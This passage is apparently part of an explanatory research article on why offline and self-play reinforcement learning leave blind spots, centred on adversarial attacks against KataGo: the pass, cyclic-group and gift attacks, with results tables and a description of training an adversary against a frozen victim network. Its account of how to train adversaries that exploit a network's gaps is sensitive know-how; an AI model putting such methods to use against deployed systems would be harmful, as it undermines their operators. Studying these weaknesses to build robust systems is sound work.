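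$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}}Q(s',a')$$

They proved that, in a finite environment without randomness, this rule learns to do at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state. The proof requires every recorded step to lead to another recorded state or to the end of the episode.

Actions in Hopper are continuous, so the exact same one almost never recurs. The practical version of batch-constrained Q-learning therefore trains a second model to generate actions similar to those in the data. This version matched or beat the agent that had collected the data in every task tested, and its value estimates were stable. When the data came from an expert, copying the expert worked better. In a follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms again did worse than the policy that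 collected the data, and a version of batch-constrained Q-learning did best.

#### Offline reinforcement learning by 2026

Learning from a fixed set of data is now called offline reinforcement learning. According to *SMAC* (2026), errors in value estimates are still the main problem offline methods try to overcome. Most methods keep the agent close to the recorded actions, keep unseen actions out of the targets, or deliberately lower the estimates for unseen actions. The last approach is called pessimism.

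Avoiding unseen actions entirely is not always best. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that reduces overestimation and keeps some of the benefit of generalisation by letting targets depend partly on actions slightly outside the data.

Unseen states can matter as much as unseen actions, and they are closer to KataGo's problem. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared agents' actions with an expert's, both in familiar states and in states the agents reached when acting on their own. They then continued training the agents in the live environment. In many tasks, the agents improved only in the states they reached themselves, and this improvement best predicted performance. The agents had already learned about as much as they could in familiar states. Data from noisier, less skilled play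 also generally produced better agents when the data covered more states.

Good coverage does not remove errors caused by bootstrapping. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps, which they had checked for coverage, from four difficult robotics tasks. None of the methods solved all four. The researchers then tested a simple task in which an agent must choose the right action in each of a long chain of states. The data covered the chain evenly, but the value errors still grew with distance from the end. Errors were much smaller with 64-step targets than with one-step targets, because the 64-step targets passed through fewer estimates. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the chain of estimates can discard information needed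 to find the best policy.

The ranking of particular methods is less certain than the mechanism behind the estimation errors. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that earlier researchers often tuned their methods in the live environment without reporting it, although offline methods are meant to learn without access to it.

### How much of this applies to AlphaZero

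AlphaZero-style training uses final game results as value labels, so the value output is never trained on a maximum over its own estimates. Errors therefore cannot pass from one value target to the next as they do in Q-learning. Training the value output on the search's estimate a few moves later would bring back some of this error propagation.

The search favours moves that lead to overrated positions, and the policy learns from the search. This can be useful during training, because the program tends to play into positions it overrates and the results can then correct its estimates. The correction depends on the copy it plays against finding the refutation, so it fails when both copies have the same blind spot. It also does little for moves that the program underrates, because the program avoids them and collects few results.

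Self-play therefore falls between the two agents in the concurrent experiment. The program acts on its mistaken estimates and can correct them from the results, but only in games against itself. Once training ends, the network stops changing, so the program will keep playing toward a position it overrates, however often an adversary wins from it.

### What the data must cover in a two-player game

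Even if self-play worked perfectly and the data contained only ideal play by both sides, the data would not be enough for an agent to learn safely in a game with two opposing players. For a single agent in an environment that does not react strategically, theorists have shown that data covering the best policy are enough, provided the algorithm is pessimistic about everything else.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out what data are needed to find a Nash equilibrium in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In these games, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

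The smallest possible case already shows the difficulty. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and the number in that cell is what the row player wins from the column player. The agent plays rows and doesn't know which of these games it is in:

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In $G_1$, the equilibrium is the first row and the first column, where the row player's payoff is 0. That payoff drops to −1 if the row player switches and rises to 1 if the column player switches. Data from perfect play in $G_1$ would therefore contain only the top-left cell.

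That cell is also 0 in $G_2$, so no one could tell $G_1$ from $G_2$ even with a million recorded plays of it. But in $G_2$ the first row is a mistake, because the column player can answer with the second column and win 1. The first row's exploitability is therefore 1 in $G_2$, compared with 0 in $G_1$.

Mixing the rows does not solve the problem. If the agent plays the first row with probability $p$, its exploitability is $1-p$ in $G_1$ and $p$ in $G_2$. These add up to 1, so its exploitability is at least one half in one of the games.

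To confirm that the top-left cell is an equilibrium, the agent needs the other cell in the first row and the other cell in the first column. These show what happens when only one player deviates. The bottom-right cell is unnecessary because both players would have to deviate to reach it.

Cui and Du's condition, which they call unilateral concentration, extends this to games with many moves. The data must cover every situation that can arise under

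$$(\mu^*,\nu)\ \text{for every } \nu \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\mu,\nu^*)\ \text{for every } \mu$$

They proved that an algorithm can learn an equilibrium from such data and that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general. In their two-by-two example, three of the four cells are known, but every algorithm still has an error of at least 0.25 in one of two possible games. The example also works when the players take turns, as they do in Go.

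Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar condition at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*. In their example, each player has three actions, and the agent needs data on five of the nine cells, those in the equilibrium's row and column. With a hundred actions each, it would need data on 199 of 10,000. The condition is demanding, but it requires much less than complete coverage.

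#### Applying the condition to self-play

Games between copies of the program mainly measure how well its strategy does against itself. Whether a strategy is an equilibrium depends on how it does against everything an opponent might try, including lines in which only the adversary makes moves that the program would almost never choose.

Random noise can give every legal move some chance of occurring, which technically satisfies the condition. But the amount of data needed depends on $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often a situation arises when one player deviates from equilibrium and how often it appears in the data. Cui and Du give an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded games, so $n$ has to grow in proportion to $C^*$ to keep the same guarantee.

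The earlier example of a line with six unlikely moves gives a ratio of 64 million. The guarantee would then require about 64 million times as many games as it would if the opponent made those moves in every game. This is a worst-case bound, and a network that generalises well may need far fewer.

The theorem applies to a learner whose only information about the game is a fixed dataset and who cannot assume that similar positions have similar values. KataGo is given the rules, searches ahead, generalises and keeps producing new games, so the theorem does not prove that it must have gaps. But the theorem explains why flawless play between copies is weak evidence of safety. A strategy that loses as soon as an opponent tries something else can produce the same record as one that nobody can exploit.

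Later work has kept the condition. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) treats it as the minimum requirement in the worst case. This line of research adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that with such a penalty the error can fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The learner then needs less data for the same accuracy, but the data must still include the one-sided deviations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*, extended the condition to games with private information, such as auctions. They found that how information is divided among the players can change which data the learner needs, because it changes how the players behave at equilibrium.

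### AlphaZero compared with exact solvers

A solver can find the best moves in Connect Four and Chomp, so researchers can use them to check whether good play in ordinary games carries over to other positions. Kong and colleagues compared AlphaZero's moves with the solver's best moves, first in full games between copies of AlphaZero and then in positions reached by random legal moves. They also trained a second version that learned the solver's best moves directly, while its search and value labels worked as before.

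| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 79% | 33 of 56 (59%) |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 85% | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 61% | 17 of 34 (50%) |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's moves | 95% | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47% | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 29 of 35 (83%) |

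The last row is the clearest example of a gap. The network played 60 full games without a mistake but missed the best move in six of 35 random positions. With so few positions, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 92%. The result was reversed on the 9 by 10 board, where the network found the best move in every random position but played only 34 of its 60 full games perfectly.

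The standard networks also did worse in random positions in all three cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because full games include many late positions with few sensible choices. In Connect Four, the solver counts a move as wrong even if it wins, but more slowly than necessary, so some mistakes would not have changed the result.

Learning the solver's moves did not correct the value labels. In Connect Four, the side in a lost position still won 17% of the time, compared with 14% under standard training. On the 9 by 10 Chomp board, the figures were 14% and 3%. A player that finds more of the best moves can still produce misleading results if its opponent, a copy of itself, fails to punish its remaining mistakes.

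Each Chomp network trained on about 7,000 games and each Connect Four network on about 14,000, a tiny fraction of what AlphaGo Zero used. More training might have removed many of the errors. The difficulty also depends on whether a simple rule exists. On square Chomp boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves, and standard AlphaZero did this in the square-board games that Kong and colleagues recorded. No rule this simple is known for the rectangular boards.

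The six misses on the 10 by 11 board do not show that an opponent could beat that network from the normal starting position. Random moves by both sides can lead to positions that a perfect first player would never allow, and Cui and Du's condition does not require the agent to handle those positions correctly. Testing whether the gaps are exploitable would require training an opponent to look for replies that lead the network into a mistake, with the network moving first from the full board.

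## Testing a network on positions outside its training games

Counting positions in the training games can show that a kind of position is rare, but a test is needed to show that the network misjudges it. The tester needs to know the correct result from a source other than the network. The test must also isolate the rare feature, because unusual positions tend to differ from ordinary ones in many ways.

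### Establishing the correct result

Researchers usually rely on a strong player to judge positions with cyclic groups. Pelrine, the Go expert among Wang and colleagues, reviewed games that KataGo lost and marked the last position from which it could still have won with best play by both sides. A person can do this because humans often find fights around a loop simple. In one game, KataGo could have saved its group until move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. Expert analysis is slow, so the samples are small. Pelrine also chose positions with a clear right and wrong move, so the results may not apply to less clear ones.

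An exact solver needs no expert judgement, but it works only on special positions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a solver for late endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate contested areas. The solver calculates the value of each area, then combines the values to find the best move on the whole board. The hardest test set was 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

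A strong KataGo network found a correct move in 58% of these puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the search grew towards 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo rated every move's winning chance below 40% and eventually used almost all its visits on a losing move. In another, it found a winning move at around 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from winning positions, most of them easier than the original puzzles. With 500 visits per move, it won from 90.8% of the positions in one set and from all of those in another.

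These errors occur in very close endgames and are quite unlike the loss of a huge group, but they show that a deeper search by the same program does not reliably give the right answer. The solver would help little with large loops, because a fight over a loop usually connects too much of the board to split into separate areas.

The tester can also play the position out and score the finished game under the rules, but the result depends on who plays. Wang and colleagues constructed a position that Black can always win with a simple strategy. Whenever White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two groups. Black eventually surrounds and captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time, so a tester relying on those games would estimate Black's chance of winning at only 60%.

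A better test is to have an expert, or an adversary trained on such fights, attack while the network defends. But a successful attack proves only that the network's defence failed. To show that the position was already lost, someone has to check that no other defence would have worked.

### Confidence in lost games

When KataGo loses to the cyclic adversary, it typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, though in some games it swings wildly first, as it did during one ko fight between moves 248 and 272. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

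Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the program gave to the actual result. A 50% prediction scores 0.69, and a 99% prediction that turns out wrong scores 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, its score was unusually high for most of the game and fell close to its normal self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

Looking only at lost games makes any forecaster seem overconfident. A perfectly calibrated program that gives itself a 99% chance of winning still loses one game in a hundred, and its log loss for that game is also 4.6. KataGo, however, loses most of its games against this adversary, so 99% cannot be a good forecast of its results.

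KataGo's estimate of a nearly 100% chance of winning is correct, in the sense that it would win with perfect play, until the last chance to save the looped group has passed. Before then, its mistake is the move it chooses. Afterward, the estimate is wrong even under perfect play, so a test of value estimates should include positions in which the group can no longer be saved.

An earlier adversary is a cleaner example. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. KataGo's value network estimated its winning chances at above 99.5% after its final move in all 250 test games, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, estimated the adversary's chances at 98.6%, and the adversary won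 98.8% of the games. Neural networks can therefore evaluate these positions accurately with the right training data.

### Positions that differ by a stone or two

To test whether the loop itself causes the error, the tester takes a position with a closed loop and changes one or two stones to open it. Everything else that matters should stay the same, including who is winning, which groups are safe and what the best moves are. If $v$ is the network's value estimate, the effect of closing the loop is

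$$\Delta = v(\text{closed}) - v(\text{open})$$

The correct difference is zero. A large $\Delta$ is therefore an error even if nobody knows exactly what either estimate should be.

Wu's comparison of closed loops and broken rings, described earlier, used this idea. A crosscut can break the ring while keeping the enemy group trapped. In a crosscut, two black stones and two white stones sit on opposite diagonals of a small square, so neither pair is connected. KataGo misjudged only the closed loops, regardless of whether the surrounding group's liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the trapped stones. This answers the objection that interior liberties might have caused the errors.

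Wang and colleagues tested pairs from several sources, including a control pair in which the change had nothing to do with a loop:

| Source of the position | Change between the two versions | Status of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Stones swap colour, opening the loop | Dead in both |
| A person's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour, opening the loop | Dead in both |
| Adapted from an adversary's game | One stone moves by one point, opening the loop | Alive in both |
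| Control, from the same game | The most recent move changes | Loop already broken in both |

For the two dead groups, many KataGo networks changed their evaluations dramatically when the loop opened, although the true score changed by at most one point. The networks evaluated these positions without search, so the effect comes from the networks themselves. These few hand-picked pairs are enough to demonstrate the effect, but measuring its typical size would take many pairs from different games, with a control change for each.

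How the tester opens the loop also matters. Wang and colleagues show KataGo misjudging a group one stone short of a closed loop, and suggest that the network probably treats such a group as closed. If the open version can be closed on the next move, a small $\Delta$ may only mean that the network gets both versions wrong. Opening the loop with a crosscut avoids this problem.

The opposite test keeps the loop closed and changes its liberties or eyes until the correct result flips. Wu prepared such positions for KataGo's training in December 2022, showing the same group with different numbers of liberties or of false eyes that the loop turns into real ones. A test set needs both safe and unsafe loops, because a network that treats every loop as safe will be right about the safe ones by accident.

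Errors can also favour either player. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one contributor pointed to a game in which KataGo failed to kill the adversary's large circular group, instead starting a complicated ko or playing elsewhere. Another replied that errors in both directions are normal when a network has not learned a concept. The examples also fit a single bias. If KataGo overrates the safety of all large loops, it will be too optimistic about its chances when the loop is its own and too pessimistic when the loop is its opponent's.

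### Activations in layer 26

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues studied has about 40 main layers. Each layer they plotted has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

The activations for the closed and open versions of each pair differed only modestly in layer 25. In layer 26, a few channels, especially two labelled M4 and K15, differed across the entire board. These channels stood out in both pairs with a dead group and more faintly in the pair where the group was alive. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair.

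The researchers also compared different versions of KataGo on the same position. M4 and K15 again stood out in the comparison between the original victim and a later network trained on cyclic positions. Training on loops therefore changed the same parts of the network that respond to opening a loop.

This connects the channels to loops but doesn't show that they cause the bad estimates, because a channel that only detected loops would look the same. The networks trained on loops also began to diverge from the others several layers earlier, most clearly around layers 21 and 22, so the error may start there. A stronger test would copy the values of M4 and K15 from the open position into the network while it evaluates the closed one. If the value estimate then recovered, the channels would be part of the cause.

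### How much search corrects the mistake

If search quickly corrects an error in the network's estimate, the error may matter little in practice. Full games measure this poorly, because a program that searches more may lose less often simply by building fewer loops. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win and gave it more visits. They later tested six more such positions, in which the capture was only three moves away.

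| Visits | Winning move chosen, ten positions | Winning move chosen, six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The zeros in the first row are by design, since KataGo had lost these games at 1,600 visits. The rest of the table shows that more search helps, but that KataGo needs a lot of it. Even for the short traps, it mostly needed at least 50,000 visits, although a person would see many of them at a glance. In the last of the six, KataGo still missed the right move at 1 million visits and found it at 2.5 million.

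Search is slow to correct the mistake because the value estimates for the positions leading up to the capture are also wrong. Until the search reaches the capture, these estimates do little to steer it toward the moves that save the group. Each additional move before the capture also multiplies the number of continuations to examine.

An adversary can exploit this by setting deeper traps. When KataGo played with 1,600 visits, its last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand. A later version of the adversary, trained against victims that searched more, beat KataGo at 10 million visits with traps that averaged 8.4 moves. Each average comes from 25 games, and the difference is statistically significant.

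Finally, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion, roughly a hundred times the search typical of computer tournaments. It still chose a losing move in all five. However, this result is compatible with a success rate as high as 45% on positions of this kind, and all five came from games in which the trap had already worked against a deep search. The test shows that extra search cannot be relied on to overcome the weakness, but not how often it would fail.

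### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu's explanation starts with the fact that, at each layer of a convolutional network, a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. A fact about one end of a group therefore reaches the other end in many small steps, and the network has to learn each step separately.

A simple way to count a group's liberties under this restriction is for each stone to pass a running total to the next. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and suppose for simplicity that no two stones share a liberty. The total that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$ is

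$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}^{(t)}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, the totals start at zero, and the sum runs over the other stones connected to $i$. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals arriving from all sides. In a group without a loop, the totals stop growing once they have reached every end of the group, and the answer is correct.

In a loop there is no end, so the same liberties go round and arrive again. If a ring of $n$ stones has $L$ evenly spread liberties, each stone's count after $t$ steps is about

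$$\frac{(2t+1)L}{n}$$

A six-by-six ring has 20 stones. If it had five liberties, it would appear to have about 20 liberties after 40 steps. A real network is more complicated than this formula, but such a count would make a group in serious danger look very safe.

To count stones or liberties correctly, a network needs some record of which ones it has already counted. If a programmer writes a routine to explore a graph and forgets to mark the places it has visited, the routine works on branching structures but fails on loops. In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, Wu suggested that networks may count eyes in the same faulty way. Natural games contain too few large loops to make the more complicated method worth learning.

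This would explain why opening the loop removes the error. It may also explain why KataGo's estimates collapse so late. A hand-written routine adds some liberty counts to KataGo's input. According to Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo, these mark groups with one, two or three liberties. These inputs would contradict an inflated count only when the loop was already close to capture.

Wu said he had no direct evidence for the details of the counting method when he proposed them in early 2023. The paired tests show that the loop matters, but other faulty methods of judging a group could produce the same pattern. Direct evidence would be a set of activations that track a liberty count and keep growing as information travels round the loop.

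### Other networks with the same weakness

Other Go networks share KataGo's fault. Wu ran test positions through ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. He had noticed the problem in ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF in 5 of 142.

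The other programs may evaluate loops no better than KataGo does, despite those low win rates. The adversary had learned how KataGo plays, and its search kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it faced a different opponent. A program with the same blind spot may prefer slightly different moves and disrupt the trap by accident. Pelrine, who could adapt, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Testing each network on the same positions is therefore a better measure of shared errors than playing full games with an adversary built for one of them.

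Because several programs share these errors, an accident in one training run or a bug in KataGo's code cannot be the sole explanation. All of these programs use both convolution and self-play, so comparing their errors does not separate the effects of the two.

#### The vision-transformer experiment

A transformer can relate distant points within a single layer, so it does not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers behind the attack had already tried convolutional networks that cover larger neighbourhoods, without success, but they trained those on old KataGo games, which made the result hard to interpret. Tseng and colleagues then trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type designed for images, from scratch. It learned only from its own self-play games, and training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor.

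The transformer's estimated rating at 32,768 visits per move was comparable to that of the strongest human professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, the researchers' page on the experiment. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary that had trained further against it. The original adversary won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack. It misjudged cyclic positions even on 11 by 11 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

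Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. It may still make the weakness worse, and the transformer could have learned a faulty method of its own. The transformer was also trained with only about a fortieth of the computation used for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, so a deeper or better-trained one might do better. KataGo switched to transformers in 2026, so researchers can repeat the paired tests on networks with much more training.

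#### A hybrid network trained on human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ten-block networks trained on the same million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server. (This Wu is not KataGo's author.) One network was purely convolutional, while the other, called ResTNet, had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten.

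The researchers first had both networks predict who would own the stones in 24 cyclic positions from the attack on KataGo, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that always output 0, meaning "undecided", would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong, and the hybrid did no better on average than a network that always output 0.

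Each network then played 30 games against the cyclic adversary from each of 24 openings that already contained a loop. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. Both networks learned from the same games, so this is good evidence that architecture affects the size of the problem. But the hybrid was the stronger player overall, which may account for part of the difference. Ju and colleagues report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which probably understates the uncertainty because each network's 720 games came from only 24 openings. They also did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid, so a tailored attack may succeed in well over 23.9% of games.

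#### Weighing the causes

A convolutional network trained on human games, which had never played itself, also misjudged loops badly. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the weakness, which complicates Tseng and colleagues' suggestion that it is a likely cause. The human and self-play training sets probably both contain too few large loops whose safety is in doubt, although nobody has counted such loops in the Tygem games.

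The best-supported explanation is that natural games contain too few useful examples and that some architectures have more trouble learning the right method from them. Self-play may also contribute by supplying wrong labels, as the previous section described. To separate the three causes, researchers would need to train the same architectures on human and self-play games with equal numbers of cyclic positions, then run the same paired tests on every trained network.

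### The gift attack

A network can also misjudge a common shape if that shape is rarely dangerous. The gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues found against a KataGo network from December 2023, exploits this kind of weakness. KataGo gives away two stones, superko blocks its recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which is usually disastrous for KataGo. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

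As noted earlier, the shape is fairly common in ordinary games and usually harmless there. Let $S$ be the set of positions with this shape and $R$ the set of positions in which superko changes the result. A network that treats every example of the shape as harmless is wrong in a share

$$\frac{d(S\cap R)}{d(S)}$$

of the cases it sees, where $d$ is again the share of the training data. This can be tiny even if $d(S)$ is large. More games with the shape will not help if superko is irrelevant in nearly all of them, since they reinforce the rule that fails. For loops, by contrast, the large shape itself is rare.

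Wu tested the network on these positions under different versions of the superko rule. Its predictions did not change, although the correct result did. The network made the opposite error in the loop pairs, where its estimate changed when it should have stayed the same.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks moves that superko currently forbids. The mark probably appears too late to help, because the recapture is still a couple of moves away when KataGo gives up the stones. Wu describes the error as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and the value estimate, which is why search corrects it more easily than mistakes about loops.

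The gift adversary was less successful against other KataGo networks, but Wu found that older networks also misevaluated the positions it produced. As with Leela Zero and ELF, an adversary's low win rate against a network did not show that the network evaluated those positions correctly. A tester looking for such gaps should vary the rules and the preceding moves as well as the stones on the board.

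## How an opponent steers play into unfamiliar positions

In the forum thread *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimates that large loops occur in under one game in a thousand, but this estimate is for games in which neither side is trying to make one. An opponent who wants a large loop can make them far more common, because the opponent chooses half the moves.

### The probability of a line of play

In self-play, as noted earlier, the probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of both players' moves, and an outside opponent can set its own factors to 1. If the victim $\pi$ has to reply with $b_1,\dots,b_n$, and $t_i$ is the position before $b_i$, what remains is

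$$P_{\text{adv}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(b_i\mid t_i)$$

Suppose a trap needs ten adversary moves, each of which self-play would choose 5% of the time, and the victim gives the required reply to each 90% of the time. The probability of this sequence in self-play is $0.05^{10}\times0.9^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 trillion. KataGo's public run would have to be some 280,000 times longer to contain it once on average. Against an adversary that always plays its ten moves, the probability is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

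The adversary controls only its own moves, so a scripted line works only if the victim gives every required reply. If a line required ten replies and the victim gave each one half the time, it would succeed about once in a thousand games. Long scripts fail even when each reply is likely. One documented trap against KataGo took about 85 moves by each side, and if the victim gave each of 85 required replies 90% of the time, it would give all of them in about one game in 7,800.

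A competent adversary therefore does not follow a script. It aims for a kind of position $K$ and picks a new route whenever the victim does something unexpected. Its best chance of reaching $K$ from a position $s$ is

$$R(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } K\\ \max_a R(s_a) & \text{on the adversary's turn}\\ \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,R(s_b) & \text{on the victim's turn}\end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the positions after moves $a$ and $b$, and $R$ is 0 if the game ends without reaching $K$. Three independent attempts at the 35% trap, for example, would succeed at least once about 72% of the time.

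The victim's probabilities $\pi(b\mid s)$ stay the same from game to game, so the adversary can learn how the victim replies in strange positions by trying them, even if those positions never appeared in the victim's training.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. They assumed that an attacker can feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but cannot see the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least that much access.

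The adversary's training largely follows KataGo's, but its search differs. On KataGo's turns, the search samples a move from the policy of KataGo's network. An ordinary tree search would use the adversary's own network for both players, so it would predict the replies of a player like the adversary instead of KataGo's. On the adversary's own turns, the search balances value estimates against exploring less-visited moves, as an ordinary search does.

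This model is good for KataGo playing without search, but it underestimates KataGo when it looks ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of KataGo's visits. The researchers used the simpler version for most of their work, and it missed some wins. In 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits per move, the adversary lost nine, and Pelrine found that it had held a winning position in five of them. When the adversary's search simulated KataGo with more visits, between 10 and 100,000 depending on the position, it found the winning move in all five.

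The adversary started from random parameters, partly to encourage exploration and partly because the assumed attacker has no access to KataGo's parameters. Its network was small, and one evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation that the victim's network needed. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, the researchers gave it a curriculum of 28 stages. It first played an early, weak KataGo network without search, and moved on to a later network each time it won more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network, it played that network with increasing search, up to 131,072 visits, and had to win 75% of its games to advance.

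Wang and colleagues tracked the computation used in training because, with enough of it, a program could beat KataGo simply by being better at Go, which would be a less interesting result. They estimated that KataGo's strongest network had taken at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor to train. Their main adversary took 2,223 days, or 14% of that. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary needed about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but its games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so deeply in the later ones.

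### The pass attack

The first adversary took much less compute to train, at 20 processor-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. By exploiting the way a game ends, it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo was using generally leave dead stones in place, and an empty area counts for a player only if all the stones bordering it are that player's. The adversary secured one corner and scattered dead stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for most of its empty territory.

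Many Go players would call this a technicality. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under these rules, that its settings specified them, and that they had switched off its optional features for imitating human passing. Both points are fair. KataGo failed under the rules it was playing by, but that failure is weak evidence of how well it judges a fight.

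A little search stopped the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. The more accurate simulation raised the win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but it won only 8% of games at 16 visits and could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

The researchers then blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was unconditionally its own. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this defended version. The defended version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

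But the defense created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, which the defended victim could not do. An adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters learned to set up seki. It consistently beat the defended victim but lost to the original one.

### The cyclic adversary's results

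After defending KataGo against the passing attack, Wang and colleagues trained another adversary from random parameters, and it learned to capture large loops of stones. It also beat KataGo without the defense, so its success did not depend on the passing rule.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Undefended | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
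| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits in all of these games, and using more did not help. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer and searches more than a hundred times as much as ELF OpenGo did when it beat top professionals.

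The last two rows are the least certain, with 95% intervals of about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so the drop between them could be chance. At 10 million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken play somewhat for a given number of visits.

These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each an average score of 0. A 72% win rate gives an average score of 0.44, so KataGo's exploitability at 10 million visits is at least about 0.44, out of a maximum of 1.

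The same adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games* lists four games in which Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on the KGS server and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its human opponents'. The researchers doubt that modeling those opponents correctly would have helped much, since the adversary did badly even against some other versions of KataGo.

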